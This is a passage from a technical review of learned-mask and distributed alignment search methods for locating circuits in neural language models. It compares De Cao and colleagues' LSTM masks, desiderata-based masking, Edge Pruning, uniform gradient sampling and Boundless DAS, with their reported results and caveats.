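The usual alternative is REINFORCE, which samples masks of 0s and 1s and makes the choices in the better-scoring ones more likely. It doesn't need to differentiate through the mask, but its gradient estimates are noisy. With the same sparsity setting, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find masks averaging 6.0 units and 87.6% accuracy, while the Hard Concrete method took half an hour to find masks averaging 4.3 units and 92.3%. With a looser sparsity setting, REINFORCE reached 100% accuracy but needed 20 units and 5.2 hours.

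Faster training does not guarantee the best mask. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) had used the same relaxation to find the fewest words that preserve a sentiment classifier's prediction. An exhaustive search on sentences of up to 25 words showed that the learned masks were optimal for 33% of them, against 9% for REINFORCE.

### Results, and the effect on other predictions

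De Cao and colleagues overwrote the chosen units either once, at the subject (a single-step intervention), or at every word before the prediction (an every-step intervention).

A mask that flips the verb might also disrupt everything else the model predicts. To discourage this, the training loss includes the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, averaged over all positions in the sentence. This term is an early form of the side-effect penalties in later methods. The table gives the accuracy and number of units for training with this term, averaged over three runs.

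| Intervention | Accuracy | Units | KL without the term | KL with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, single-step | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Number, every-step | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Gender, single-step | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Gender, every-step | 100% | 3.3 | 0.104 | 0.075 |

Overwriting fewer than 0.5% of the units is enough to flip most predictions. On number agreement, the KL term hardly changed the accuracy or the number of units. De Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that specialised neurons handle the task and have no other discernible role. The evidence that they have no other role is thin, because all the sentences came from templates with short word lists (the number task used 20 nouns and 15 verbs), and the KL term only covers what the units do in such sentences.

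### Twenty-five runs, several masks

De Cao and colleagues tested how stable the masks were by repeating the number experiment, with 25 every-step runs and 10 single-step runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each unit was selected.

| Unit | Layer | Every-step | Single-step | Found by zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 1 | 100% | 100% | no |
| 93 | 1 | 0% | 100% | no |
| 224 | 1 | 32% | 0% | no |
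| 357 | 1 | 0% | 30% | no |
| 498 | 1 | 100% | 100% | no |
| 571 | 1 | 0% | 60% | no |
| 630 | 1 | 56% | 100% | no |
| 776 | 2 | 100% | 0% | yes |
| 988 | 2 | 44% | 0% | yes |

Every-step training always selected units 79, 498 and 776. It also selected unit 224 in 8 runs, unit 630 in 14 and unit 988 in 11. Accuracy hardly varied in the three runs of the earlier summary (a standard deviation of 0.2 points), so the different masks probably all work. Training only one mask would not have shown which of its units were optional. The counts for units 630 and 988 add up to 25, as they would if each of the 25 runs had included one or the other, but the paper does not report which units occurred together.

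De Cao and colleagues say the reappearance of units 776 and 988 confirms the earlier findings. This is fair for 776, but 988 is missing from 14 of the 25 masks, even though zeroing it leaves the model close to guessing on hard singular sentences. The two methods can give different results because zeroing tests whether the network needs a unit, while the mask is trained to find a small set of units that can control the output.

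Neither unit 776 nor unit 988 appears in any single-step mask, probably because of how an LSTM stores information. Each unit has an internal memory, separate from its activation, and computes a new activation from that memory at every word. Lakretz and colleagues showed that these two units keep the subject's number in this memory until the verb. Overwriting the activation once leaves the memory intact, so the unit recovers at the next word. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the single-step units start the memory rather than maintain it. The neurons found to carry number therefore depend on when the experimenter intervenes.

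The gender masks varied more. Ten single-step runs used ten different units between them, and only three of these appeared in every run. One of the three, unit 288, received nearly the same value whether the aim was "he" (−1.00) or "she" (−0.89 on average), so it can't be what determines which pronoun the network chooses.

De Cao and colleagues also trained five new LSTMs from different random starts and found 4.7 units on average, with 88.7% accuracy. The size of the masks is therefore stable, but their membership can't be compared by unit number, because those numbers have no common meaning across separately trained networks.

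Even a unit that every run selects may be replaceable, since training may pick the strongest option each time. One can test this directly by excluding that unit and training again. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for masks over the connections of GPT-2. Their masks set everything outside the selected connections to zero, so they are not source swaps either.

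They first trained 20 masks that differed only in their random starting point. On indirect object identification, each mask kept about 990 connections and had nearly perfect accuracy. Together the masks used 6,560 connections, but only 20 appeared in every mask. Across nine tasks, the shared connections made up between 0.3% and 1.0% of all those used, with accuracies of about 95% to 100%. When they penalised overlap with a previous mask, they found two masks for indirect object identification that had 100% accuracy and shared only 4.1% of their connections.

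Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism underlies a task. The 20 shared connections still deserve attention, because 20 random masks of this size would almost certainly share none. The team also found three connections that give 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing these three from the existing masks cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and training new masks without them produced none above 80% on the whole task. But after splitting the task by the order of the names, Chen and colleagues found sparse masks that worked for each half without any of the three.

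The choice of loss also affects how similar the learned masks are. Chen and colleagues retrained masks with Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, using two losses. The least similar pair of masks for indirect object identification shared 6.4% of their connections when the loss concerned only the task's answer, and 34% when the masks had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The LSTM experiments used a ratio of two word probabilities, which constrains the mask only weakly, so many masks can satisfy it.

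### Are causal neuron sets unique, and do they transfer?

Training finds one mask at a time, so even many runs can miss alternatives. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoided this by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. For each question, Yavuz took the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six ranked by a gradient estimate, then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. The neurons were inside the MLP blocks of small transformers, and Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

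The first experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Setting the twelve neurons to zero cut the model's margin (its preference for the right answer over the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the same twelve also worked on rephrased and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations barely differed between questions. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer relied on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons held information about a particular city.

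This problem could affect any method that overwrites neurons with fixed values, including the LSTM masks. It applies to the masks only partly, because disruption alone would not turn singular verbs plural and plural verbs singular, but it may explain a unit such as 288. One could check by giving the chosen units their values from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. De Cao and colleagues report no such test.

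Yavuz's second experiment did use source swaps. The base was a two-step question, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). The source question covered only the first step, who the main character is (Simba). Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, swapping the twelve neurons made the model prefer the source's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Swapping random neurons never did, although Yavuz drew only one random group per question.

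The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped it. That count is a minimum, because Yavuz searched only the twelve selected neurons. Yavuz found such pairs in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

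The groups transferred well to other wordings of the same question, but not to other questions. On its own question, a group typically removed 1.5 to 1.9 times the original margin, where anything above 1 flips the answer. On other questions, it removed 0.09 to 0.18 times the margin. Part of the effect was disruption, since values from a two-step question unrelated to Simba still removed about 0.85 to 0.92 of the margin.

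### Number agreement in transformers

More recent work on number agreement uses transformers and mostly ranks neurons instead of learning a mask. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with a gradient method. With all but about 200 of these neurons fixed at their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb.

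Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, narrowed the circuit for number agreement in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model, to 18 neurons and one attention head. They ranked neurons by a gradient score, added a few by hand and removed those that made little difference. They then tested the result with source swaps between sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which the LSTM experiments did not do. Swapping these components moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way to its value on the other sentence. They do not regard the set as complete, because a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information.

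They also followed the model through training. It learned agreement within the first 2% of training steps, and its accuracy changed little after that. Early on, two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the verb. Later, a head two layers below did most of this transfer.

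## Weights on attention heads and connections: variable binding in LLaMA-13B

Masks can cover attention heads and MLP blocks instead of single neurons. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), Davies, Nadeau and colleagues trained such a mask on LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model, to find the components that look up a variable's value. If a prompt sets x to 52 and y to 13 and asks for x + y, the model has to retrieve the 52 before it can add. They suspected that some components copy x's value to the last token, where later components combine it with y's value. Unlike the LSTM masks, theirs swapped in activations from real source runs.

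### Stating what a swap should do

Davies and colleagues began with desiderata, which are requirements that the right components should meet when swapped. Each desideratum is a set of triples. A triple contains a base input (which they call the original), a source input (the alternate) and a target output, which the model should give after the swap. The target output may be the base's answer, the source's answer or a third value.

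In the value-dependence triples, the source gives x a different value and the target is the source's answer. If the source sets x to 31 and leaves y at 13, the altered run should answer 44 instead of 65. In the operation-invariance triples, the source keeps the values but changes addition to subtraction, or the reverse, and the target is the base's answer. The source's answer is 39, but the altered run should still give 65, because x is 52 in both prompts.

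A component that carries the finished result would pass the value-dependence test, because it would bring in 44, but fail the operation-invariance test, because it would bring in 39. A component that carries only x would pass both tests.

### Clamped weights and a square-root penalty

The mask has one weight w for each of the model's 1,640 components, which are 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLP blocks. Davies and colleagues altered only what each component writes at the last token, setting it to

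w × v + (1 − w) × v_a

where v is the component's own value and v_a is its value on the source. A weight of 1 therefore means no swap and a weight of 0 means a full swap, the reverse of the convention used for m.

The weights are ordinary numbers instead of random gates, and each is clamped between 0 and 1 after every training step. The loss uses the gap between the model's scores for the source's answer and the base's answer. Training widens this gap on value-dependence triples and narrows it on operation-invariance triples, alternating between the two sets to save memory.

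An l0.5 penalty keeps the number of swapped components small. Under the paper's convention, it has to act on 1 − w, the share taken from the source, and it sums the square roots of these shares. The penalty is 1 for one full swap, 1.41 for two half swaps, and 2 for four quarter swaps. A penalty on the plain sum would be 1 in all three cases, so the square root favours a few full swaps over many partial ones. The square root is also steeper near zero, with a slope of 0.5 at a share of 1 and 5 at a share of 0.01, so training tends to remove small shares altogether. However, a component whose share has reached zero is hard to restore, even if other changes to the mask have made it useful.

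Davies and colleagues rounded the weights to 0 or 1 at the end. Rounding usually had little effect on how well the mask met the desiderata. They attribute this to the penalty.

### Why the weights depend on each other

The value v in the formula is what the component computes in the altered run, so it reflects any swaps in earlier layers. Suppose a head in layer 12 retrieves x's value and a head in layer 18 only passes it on. Once training has fully swapped the layer 12 head, the layer 18 head computes its source value v_a without being swapped. Its weight then makes no difference to the output, and the penalty pushes that weight back to "no swap". The final mask contains only the layer 12 head, although both heads carry the value.

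Conversely, if the answer changes only when two heads change together, training can lower both weights at once. A component's weight therefore describes what swapping it adds to the other swaps in the mask, and a component absent from the mask may still be involved.

### Ten components, and what they carry

Davies and colleagues used 90 training and 90 test examples and counted an answer as correct if its first digit was correct. The table gives accuracy on the test examples and results on multiplication, which did not appear in training.

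| Mask | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) | Components swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% | 0 |
| Value dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% | 10 |
| Both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% | 10 |

The row without a mask is the baseline for the other rows. In the operation-invariance test, an ideal swap would leave the answer unchanged, so 91% is roughly the ceiling. The 18% for value dependence presumably comes mostly from pairs whose answers share a first digit.

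Training on value dependence alone gave the best score on that test, but the operation invariance score fell to 11%, about the rate at which two random first digits match. The resulting mask contained ten MLP blocks between layers 18 and 36, mostly late ones. Adding operation invariance to the training produced a mask with nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and the MLP block in layer 27. Davies and colleagues suggest that the late MLP blocks write the finished result, while the heads copy the value of x. The layer 27 block appears in both masks, so its role is less clear than that of the heads.

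The value-dependence triples change x and the answer together, so they cannot distinguish a component that carries x from one that carries the result. A mask selects the components that the contrasts in its training examples single out, and the experimenter's name for the mask may be more specific than those contrasts. Even with both desiderata, a component that carried both x and y could pass, because neither desideratum tests y separately. Triples in which only y differs, with the base's answer as the target, would reveal such a component.

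The multiplication results are good evidence that the ten components are not used only for addition and subtraction. Swapping them produced the source's answer on 84% of multiplication problems, compared with 11% without a swap, and changing between addition and multiplication rarely disturbed the answer.

The exact percentages are less certain. Davies and colleagues chose the penalty strength after comparing masks of different sizes on held-out problems, and settled on about ten components, the smallest number that scored well. The test examples were therefore also used for tuning, although a mask this small has limited capacity to memorise its training set. Each test example is also worth at least 1.1 percentage points, so the difference between 84% and 82% means little.

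### Choosing between hypotheses: which box holds the apple?

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used the method, by then called desiderata-based component masking, to compare three explanations of how a language model recalls what a box contains. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F", and then ask what one box contains. In Llama-7B, they first found 72 attention heads that could do the task with all other heads fixed at their average values. They sorted these heads into four groups and asked whether each group carries the object itself, the label of the box, or the object's position in the list.

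A shortened example shows how the triples separate these possibilities. In the base, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the source, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C.

| What the heads might carry | Box queried in the source | Target after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The object | B | cup |
| The box label | Y | pot |
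| The position | C | cross |

Heads that carry the position would produce "cross", the third object in the base, although the source never mentions a cross. With the same source, heads that carry the object would instead produce "computer".

Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each hypothesis and group, with 1,000 training and 500 evaluation examples. They replaced the square-root penalty with the sum of the shares. The object mask selected all 40 heads in the group that feeds the answer most directly. The position mask selected 5 of 7 heads in one earlier group and 14 of 20 in another. The five heads in the remaining group responded little to any of the three contrasts. The team also swapped the selected heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and found that the groups had the same roles.

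These masks selected only from heads that another method had already found, and selecting all 40 heads does not narrow that group down. The masks do show what kind of information each group carries.

"Position" is also a loose description. Prakash and colleagues changed the source text in eleven ways and tested whether the position heads still pointed to the expected object. With seven boxes, guessing would be right 14% of the time. Accuracy was 34% to 38% when the source had filler text or different commas. It fell to 25% with an extra box and object at the start, and to 16% when the sentence for the queried box named the box before the object. They speculate that the model counts pairs of boxes and objects from the start of the text, and that the wording that links a box to its object also matters. The original triples could not have shown this, because the base and source had the same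 layout.

### A mask over singular vectors: tracking beliefs

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to directions inside the residual stream instead of whole components. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct has to output the drink that one character believes a container holds. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second drink, and only later retrieves the word.

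They tested this by swapping the residual stream at the last token. The base mentions beer and then coffee, and its answer is "coffee". The source's answer is "tea", the first drink in its story. A swap that transfers the order should change the output to "beer", the first drink in the base, whereas a swap that transfers the word should change it to "tea". The output was "beer" after swaps between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" after swaps beyond layer 56.

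To find the directions responsible, the team collected activations from 500 samples at the chosen site and computed their singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the activations extend along them. They then gave each direction a weight, this time with 1 meaning a full swap. With V for the matrix of singular vectors and M for a diagonal matrix of the weights, the altered state is

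h = P × s + (I − P) × b, where P = (VM)(VM)ᵀ

Each weight appears twice in P, so its effect is squared. For example, a weight of 0.5 during training moves a direction only a quarter of the way to its source value. Squaring makes no difference once the weights are 0 or 1, but it is another reason not to interpret an intermediate weight as an amount of information.

Each mask had 80 training and 80 validation examples, and its weights were clamped during training and rounded for evaluation. One pass through 80 examples in batches of four gives 20 updates. At the paper's learning rate of 0.01, the optimiser would typically move a weight by at most about 0.01 per update, or 0.2 in total, so a weight's starting value could largely determine which way it rounds.

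On these stories, swapping only the selected directions had the same effects in the same layers as swapping the whole vector, so those directions are sufficient to produce the effects. Unlike the rotation in distributed alignment search, the singular vectors are computed from the activations alone, so training cannot adjust them to produce the desired answer.

On another set of stories, BigToM, swapping the whole vector transferred the order between layers 33 and 51 and the word after layer 59, close to the original results. But the subspaces that held the order at the last token differed significantly between the two datasets. The model may use different directions for different kinds of text, or each mask may have picked up features of its own small dataset. Prakash and colleagues leave the question open. The evidence that the model uses the same mechanism on both datasets is therefore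 stronger for the layers than for the directions.

### Edge Pruning: a weight for every connection

An attention head's output can reach many later components, and a mask over heads treats all of these uses alike. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each connection its own weight. The input to component i is a sum over everything upstream of it:

input to i = Σ_j [z_ji × y_j + (1 − z_ji) × ỹ_j]

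Here y_j is component j's output in the altered run, and ỹ_j is its output on the source, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the corrupted example. The sum also includes the token embeddings. Because every component receives a different mixture, a single running residual stream is not enough. Bhaskar and colleagues store each earlier output separately and add up the right mixture for each component, which takes more memory.

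The aim also differs from that of Davies and colleagues, who looked for swaps that produce a chosen answer. Edge Pruning looks for the few connections that must keep their base values for the model's predictions to survive when all the others take source values. Training works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source and store every component's output.
2. Draw a weight for each connection from the Hard Concrete distribution, as in the LSTM experiments. Draw one for each component too, and multiply each connection's weight by that of the component it comes from.
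3. Run the model on the base with the mixed inputs and measure the KL divergence from its unaltered predictions.
4. Adjust the distributions to lower this divergence, with a penalty that pushes the share of removed connections towards a target. The target rises during training.
5. Apply a threshold to the final weights, so that each connection is either in the circuit or out of it.

Bhaskar and colleagues added the component weights because it was hard to remove enough connections by training connection weights alone, and a single component weight can remove many connections at once.

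They compared Edge Pruning with EAP, which scores connections by their slope at the unaltered run, and with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. The table shows results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small with about 96.6% of connections removed. A lower divergence means the circuit better preserves the model's predictions.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
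|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Only Edge Pruning did better than a random choice between the two names in the sentence, which would give a divergence of 0.69. Its advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as a version with a single sentence template, where the three methods performed similarly unless they had to remove very many connections. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which averages slopes along a path.

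Edge Pruning also recovered the known circuits of two small programs compiled into transformers, although in that test the removed connections carried zeros instead of source values.

The largest experiment used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 connections, on true-or-false expressions such as "(not False) and False". Bhaskar and colleagues trained one mask on prompts with instructions and another on prompts with three worked examples. The instruction circuit kept 1,041 connections and had 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. The worked-example circuit kept 1,464 connections and had 87.25% accuracy, against 89.25% for the full model. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% and 91.25% of questions, respectively, so they matched it less closely than the small differences in accuracy suggest.

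The two circuits share 653 connections, while random sets of the same sizes would share 0.4 on average. With only the shared connections, the model's accuracy was 72.5% with instructions and 68.25% with worked examples. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The shared connections make up 63% of the smaller circuit, but how to interpret that figure depends partly on how much two masks for the same kind of prompt would overlap. Chen and colleagues' later results on GPT-2 suggest that even those masks could overlap by well below 100%.

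### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, asked which random weights would give the most useful gradients. They wanted each connection to end up either in the circuit or out of it, but training the weights directly can leave a connection at whatever intermediate strength works best. They therefore trained the probability θ that each connection belongs to the circuit.

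Whether θ should be raised in training depends on the difference in loss between keeping a connection and replacing it. Let α be the share of the base value that the connection keeps, so that α = 1 means no swap (the reverse of the earlier use of α). As in integrated gradients, the difference equals the average slope of the loss between α = 0 and α = 1, but Li and Janson use a random point instead of a fixed set of steps. For a single connection, the slope at one random α equals the difference on average, however sharply the loss jumps between the two ends. Individual estimates can still be very noisy, because most draws miss a narrow jump and a few land on a steep slope.

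Estimating this difference for one connection at a time would take too long, so uniform gradient sampling handles many at once. With w = θ(1 − θ), each connection's α is

- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

A connection's θ gets a gradient only when the connection's value is partial. A quarter of draws are partial at θ = 0.5 but fewer than 1% at θ = 0.99, so partial swaps become rare as training converges on a circuit.

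The method assumes that partial swaps have little effect on each other's slopes. This is a strong assumption early in training, because Li and Janson start each θ at about 0.73, which makes roughly 20% of draws partial. In GPT-2 Small, about 6,400 connections then carry a mixture at the same time. The assumption becomes more plausible as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

By the end of training, nearly all connections were clearly included or excluded, so the exact cut-off made little difference. With Li and Janson's version of Hard Concrete sampling, many connections still fell in between after 10,000 batches.

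On indirect object identification, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 connections, about 1.2% of the total, with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many connections. Across two tasks and four ways of replacing the removed connections, the method gave a lower divergence than ACDC, EAP and Hard Concrete sampling at any given circuit size. Li and Janson also ran Bhaskar and colleagues' implementation of Edge Pruning, and their own Hard Concrete version did at least as well.

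With source values on the removed connections, random circuits of 400 to 500 connections had an average divergence of 4.26, compared with 0.19 for a trained circuit in the same size range. The model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which connections remain.

One of the four replacements is a learned constant, like the learned vector in the LSTM experiments. Li and Janson update this constant only through connections where α is exactly 0. Otherwise, training could find a constant that works well when blended with the base value but poorly on its own. The LSTM masks could have had this problem too, since the vector and the weights were trained together.

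### Learned masks against gradient scores

Mueller and colleagues compared uniform gradient sampling with gradient scores in the circuit track of the MIB benchmark. They did not test Edge Pruning. For a circuit C, they define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the base's answer and the source's answer, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's gap. They measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of connections. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the resulting curve and 1, so lower is better.

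The table shows the three combinations of task and model tested with uniform gradient sampling. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit. The score in that column is the probability that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen2.5-0.5B (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
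|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| A real swap for each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The learned mask, uniform gradient sampling, roughly matched the gradient scores on indirect object identification but did clearly worse on multiple choice. It also needed too much memory for the larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best overall and that uniform gradient sampling is competitive on this measure. The mask was less competitive on their other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer even more strongly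 than the full model does. The researchers expected this because the mask is trained to reproduce the model's behaviour, including the effects of components that work against the right answer.

Real swaps did badly on Qwen2.5 even though they measure each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real swaps because these are slow, but they also point out that the effects of individual connections may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Learned masks take such combinations into account, but this one didn't perform best either.

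These results seem to conflict with Li and Janson's, where the learned mask clearly beat EAP on the same task in GPT-2 Small. The measures differ, and much of the disagreement may come from circuit size. CMD averages over the share of connections kept, so circuits that keep less than 5% of them cover only 5% of the range. Li and Janson's 385-connection circuit keeps 1.2%, and a method could be much better at finding circuits that small yet gain almost nothing in CMD. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against learned masks for finding very small circuits, but it shows that they have no general advantage over a good gradient score.

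The two approaches can also be combined. Edge Pruning is slower on small datasets and took 32 high-end GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, so Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast approximate method first. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition, one team used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning and reported better benchmark results.

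## Boundless distributed alignment search: a price comparison in Alpaca

The masks described so far weight units that were fixed before training began: neurons, attention heads, connections, or singular vectors computed from the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also learns the units themselves, as rotated directions. Geiger and colleagues developed DAS on networks small enough to try several numbers of directions by hand. Wu and colleagues extended it to Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to use.

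### DAS: a learned rotation with a fixed size

To run DAS, the experimenter picks a site, an algorithm with a causal variable, and a number k of directions. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Take a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its source value.
2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply both states at the site by a matrix R. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated state with the source's, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its run on the base.
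3. Measure the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer, and adjust R to lower it.

R must be orthogonal, meaning its rows are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Such a matrix preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose undoes it. Swapping the first k coordinates therefore changes the state only within a k-dimensional subspace and leaves the component perpendicular to that subspace at its base value.

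Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, IIA on the training pairs was 0.88 with one direction per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. The best groups of whole neurons that a search found reached only 0.60.

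IIA also rose with size in the best layer of BERT, an older language model, from 0.96 with 64 directions per variable to 1.00 with 256. This makes the right size hard to choose. A larger subspace can contain a smaller one plus directions that make no difference, so the highest IIA does not identify the smallest sufficient size. Trying every size for a vector of 1,024 numbers would also take 1,024 training runs per variable.

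Geiger and colleagues also tested whether a subspace held the variable itself or only the inputs needed to compute it. They trained a second rotation inside the first to look for the identity of a single input. In the equality network this failed, with an IIA of about 0.51, close to chance, so the subspace encoded whether two objects matched, not which objects they were. The result was the opposite for BERT, whose task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS had found a subspace for "the first word entails the second", but that subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97. Swapping it had the predicted effect, but the swap moved the words' identities rather than the entailment relation.

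### A boundary that training can move

Boundless DAS places boundaries along the list of rotated coordinates. Variable j gets the coordinates between boundary b_j and boundary b_{j+1}, and the list of boundaries starts at 0. The weight of coordinate k in the mask for variable j is

m_jk = sigmoid((k − b_j) / β) × sigmoid((b_{j+1} − k) / β)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The first factor is close to 1 well above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 well below the upper one, so the product is high only between the two. The temperature β sets how gradual the edges are.

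Each variable can take its value from a different source. With n variables and sources s_1 to s_n, the altered state is

h = R⁻¹((1 − m_1 − … − m_n) × Rb + m_1 × Rs_1 + … + m_n × Rs_n)

so the base supplies whatever share the sources leave over. With one source, this is the rotated swap from the start of the report. Training adjusts R and the boundaries together to lower the cross-entropy between the network's output after this swap and the algorithm's answer.

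The sigmoid equals 0.9 at x = ln 9, or about 2.2, and 0.1 at x = −2.2. Near an upper boundary, the weights therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.1 across an edge about 4.4β coordinates wide, where β is the temperature. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training, which narrowed the edge from about 220 coordinates to 0.44, less than the gap between neighbouring coordinates. The table shows the weights for a variable whose boundaries are 0 and 300.4.

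| Coordinate | β = 50 | β = 10 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 301 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 410 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Coordinate 0 keeps a weight of 0.5 because the published pseudocode counts from 0, which puts that coordinate exactly on the lower boundary. This affects only one of the 4,096 coordinates.

A wide edge gives the boundary a useful gradient. Ignoring the lower boundary, a small increase in the upper boundary b changes the loss at the rate

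∂L/∂b = Σ_k (∂L/∂m_k) × m_k × (1 − m_k) / β

A coordinate influences whether the boundary should move only if its weight is well away from both 0 and 1. At a temperature of β = 50, a few hundred coordinates meet this condition, but at β = 0.1 at most one or two do. Training therefore has to settle the width while the edge is still wide. The first author's tutorial, *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), lowers the temperature in equal steps over 1,500 batches. Halfway through, the edge still covers 110 coordinates, and it is narrower than one coordinate only for the last four batches.

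### What the mask can learn

Binarising this mask for evaluation changes little if the temperature has reached its final value, because almost every weight is then very close to 0 or 1. Binarising caused a problem for neuron masks because a partial weight could match an answer by scaling a neuron, but this hardly happens here.

The mask is also much simpler than a neuron mask, which selects individual neurons. In Boundless DAS, the rotation can list any perpendicular directions in any order, so training can place the useful ones first. The mask then only specifies how many directions to swap for each variable, a single number between 0 and 4,096.

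Once the mask is binary, even the order of the swapped directions stops mattering. The altered state is then

h = b + P(s − b)

where P projects onto the swapped subspace. Any other set of perpendicular axes for the same subspace gives the same P, so the swapped coordinates have no ranking. The final weights of 1 do not say that the first direction matters more than the two-hundredth, or that either matters on its own.

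Information about individual neurons has to come from the rotation matrix R. *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), Stanford's project page for this work, suggests deriving a weight for each original coordinate from the rotation. One natural choice is the sum of the squares of the first n entries in neuron i's column of R, where n is the number of swapped directions. This sum is 1 if the neuron's axis lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The values for all neurons add up to n, so in a subspace of 300 directions the average neuron has a value of 0.07, regardless of the subspace's function.

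### The price task

Wu and colleagues needed a task that an off-the-shelf model could do well and that involved an intermediate step. They tried mathematics, logic and coding tasks on several open models of the time, but the models mostly failed, so they chose a price comparison instead. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gives the item's price. All the amounts are between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The two bounds are 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors with narrower or wider gaps. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

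They tested four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- Left Boundary has one true-or-false variable, whether the price is above the lower bound. The output step checks the upper bound.
- Left and Right Boundary has a variable for each bound and answers yes if both are true.
- Mid-point Distance computes the midpoint of the bounds and answers yes if the price is within half the length of the bracket from it. The swap targets the midpoint.
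- Bracket Identity passes the two bounds as a single variable to the output step, which then compares the price with them.

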